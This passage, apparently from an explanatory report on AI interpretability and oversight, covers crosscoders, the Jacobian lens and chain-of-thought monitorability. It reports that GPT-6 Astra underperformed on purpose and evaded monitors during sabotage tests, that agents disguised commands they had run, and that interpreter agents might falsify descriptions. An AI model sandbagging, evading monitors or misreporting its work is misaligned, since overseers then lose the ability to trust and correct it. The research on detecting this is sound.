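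Crosscoders can also compare models that share no parameters. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which come from different companies. It then translated persona vectors, found in Llama by another method, into Qwen. For each vector, it measured how closely the vector matched each feature's direction in Llama, then combined the same features' directions in Qwen in those proportions. The translated vectors worked in Qwen. This is encouraging for carrying findings from one generation of models to the next, but the two models are about the same size, and a much larger model might divide the same trait into finer parts.

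### Written reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Developers also rely on a model's chain of thought, which they can read without special tools. Its monitorability is the extent to which a reader can tell from it what the model is doing and why. In a 2025 paper, several OpenAI researchers and others called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo recalled when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

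OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths".

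These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and it judges Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

The two findings are hard to interpret together because a drop in flags can reflect weaker detection rather than better behavior. If each model misbehaved 100 times and a monitor caught 80 cases with Sol but only 40 with Astra, the number of flags would halve even though the models behaved the same. Weaker detection probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since a monitor that also examines actions would be less affected and OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better. But a detection rate measured on one model can't be assumed to hold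 for its successor, even when both write their reasoning in plain English. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

### The global workspace result

Anthropic had published work on one such method in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a network into words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ would affect the final layer's activations at the same position and all later ones. They average this over 1,000 texts:

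$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by the model's output weights gives a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Because of the averaging, the scores reflect which words the activation generally makes the model more likely to output, rather than its effect in one sentence.

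Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The larger models show no sign of being harder to read, but 50 questions are too few to show that they are easier.

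Only about 25 of these word directions are active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. But they matter a great deal for reasoning. On another set of 90 questions, the researchers split the representation of the intermediate concept into a part that the lens could express in words and a much larger remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. The researchers compare this small set of widely used concepts to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious thought, but they take no position on whether the models have experiences.

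The result also led to a successful prediction about further training. If a model reasons with concepts that it is disposed to put into words, teaching it what to say when interrupted should also change how it behaves without interruption. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when asked to pause and reflect, without training it on the rest of the task. On a test of whether the model would admit that an agent had invented a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even without a request to reflect. Suppressing 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. A second test of deception also showed a large improvement, but suppressing such directions reversed only part of it.

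This is good evidence that some structure remains readable in large commercial models, but it doesn't show that the important structure will always be readable. The lens finds only concepts with a one-word name, and its output is mostly meaningless in the first third of the network. Well-practised behaviour can also bypass the workspace. For example, when Sonnet 4.5 continued a Spanish passage, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace had no effect, though the same exchange changed its answer to a direct question about the language. A harmful habit that training had reinforced often enough might bypass the workspace too. The researchers do not claim that monitoring the workspace is sufficient, and they do not know how its structure changes with model size.

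Suppressing the workspace badly damaged the model's ability to solve arithmetic problems directly, but did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps. A system given more time to reason may therefore keep less of its reasoning in its activations and more in its text, where a monitor has to rely on what the system writes.

### Interpretation by AI agents

If AI agents could interpret every new model from scratch, it would matter less whether old explanations carried over. Tigges and colleagues' agents already run experiments on neurons and describe the neurons, and more capable agents should do this better. Some methods are also easy to repeat. The Jacobian lens needs one matrix per layer, which researchers compute once for each model. Other methods require much more work. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested SAE features on only one of its five models, partly because the other four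 would have needed 108 newly trained dictionaries.

It is harder to know whether the agents' interpretations are correct. The global workspace paper warns that methods which describe activations in free text can produce plausible accounts that do not reflect what is in the network. Researchers can catch many such errors by using each description to predict activations on new text, as Tigges and colleagues did. But if the interpreting model was trained on much the same data as the model it studies, the two may share blind spots, and a second interpreter of the same kind would repeat the mistake.

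An interpreter might also mislead people deliberately. METR found that agents disguised some of the commands they had run, which suggests that developers should not take an agent's report of its own experiments on trust. Random checks would be unlikely to catch a careful deceiver. If an agent describes a million neurons and falsifies 20 of the descriptions, a person who checks 1,000 at random has about a 2% chance of finding even one of the false ones, and the overall accuracy would look excellent.

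Developers could use an older model, which they have had longer to study, to interpret a newer one, but this may fail if the newer model is much more capable. They could also, as Goodfire suggests, use one set of interpretability techniques to shape a model and a different set to test it, so that the model has less opportunity to adapt to the tests. This helps only if the two sets fail in different ways.

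Compact proofs would remove the need for trust, because an agent could search for the explanation and a simple program could check the result. So far, such proofs exist only for very small networks.
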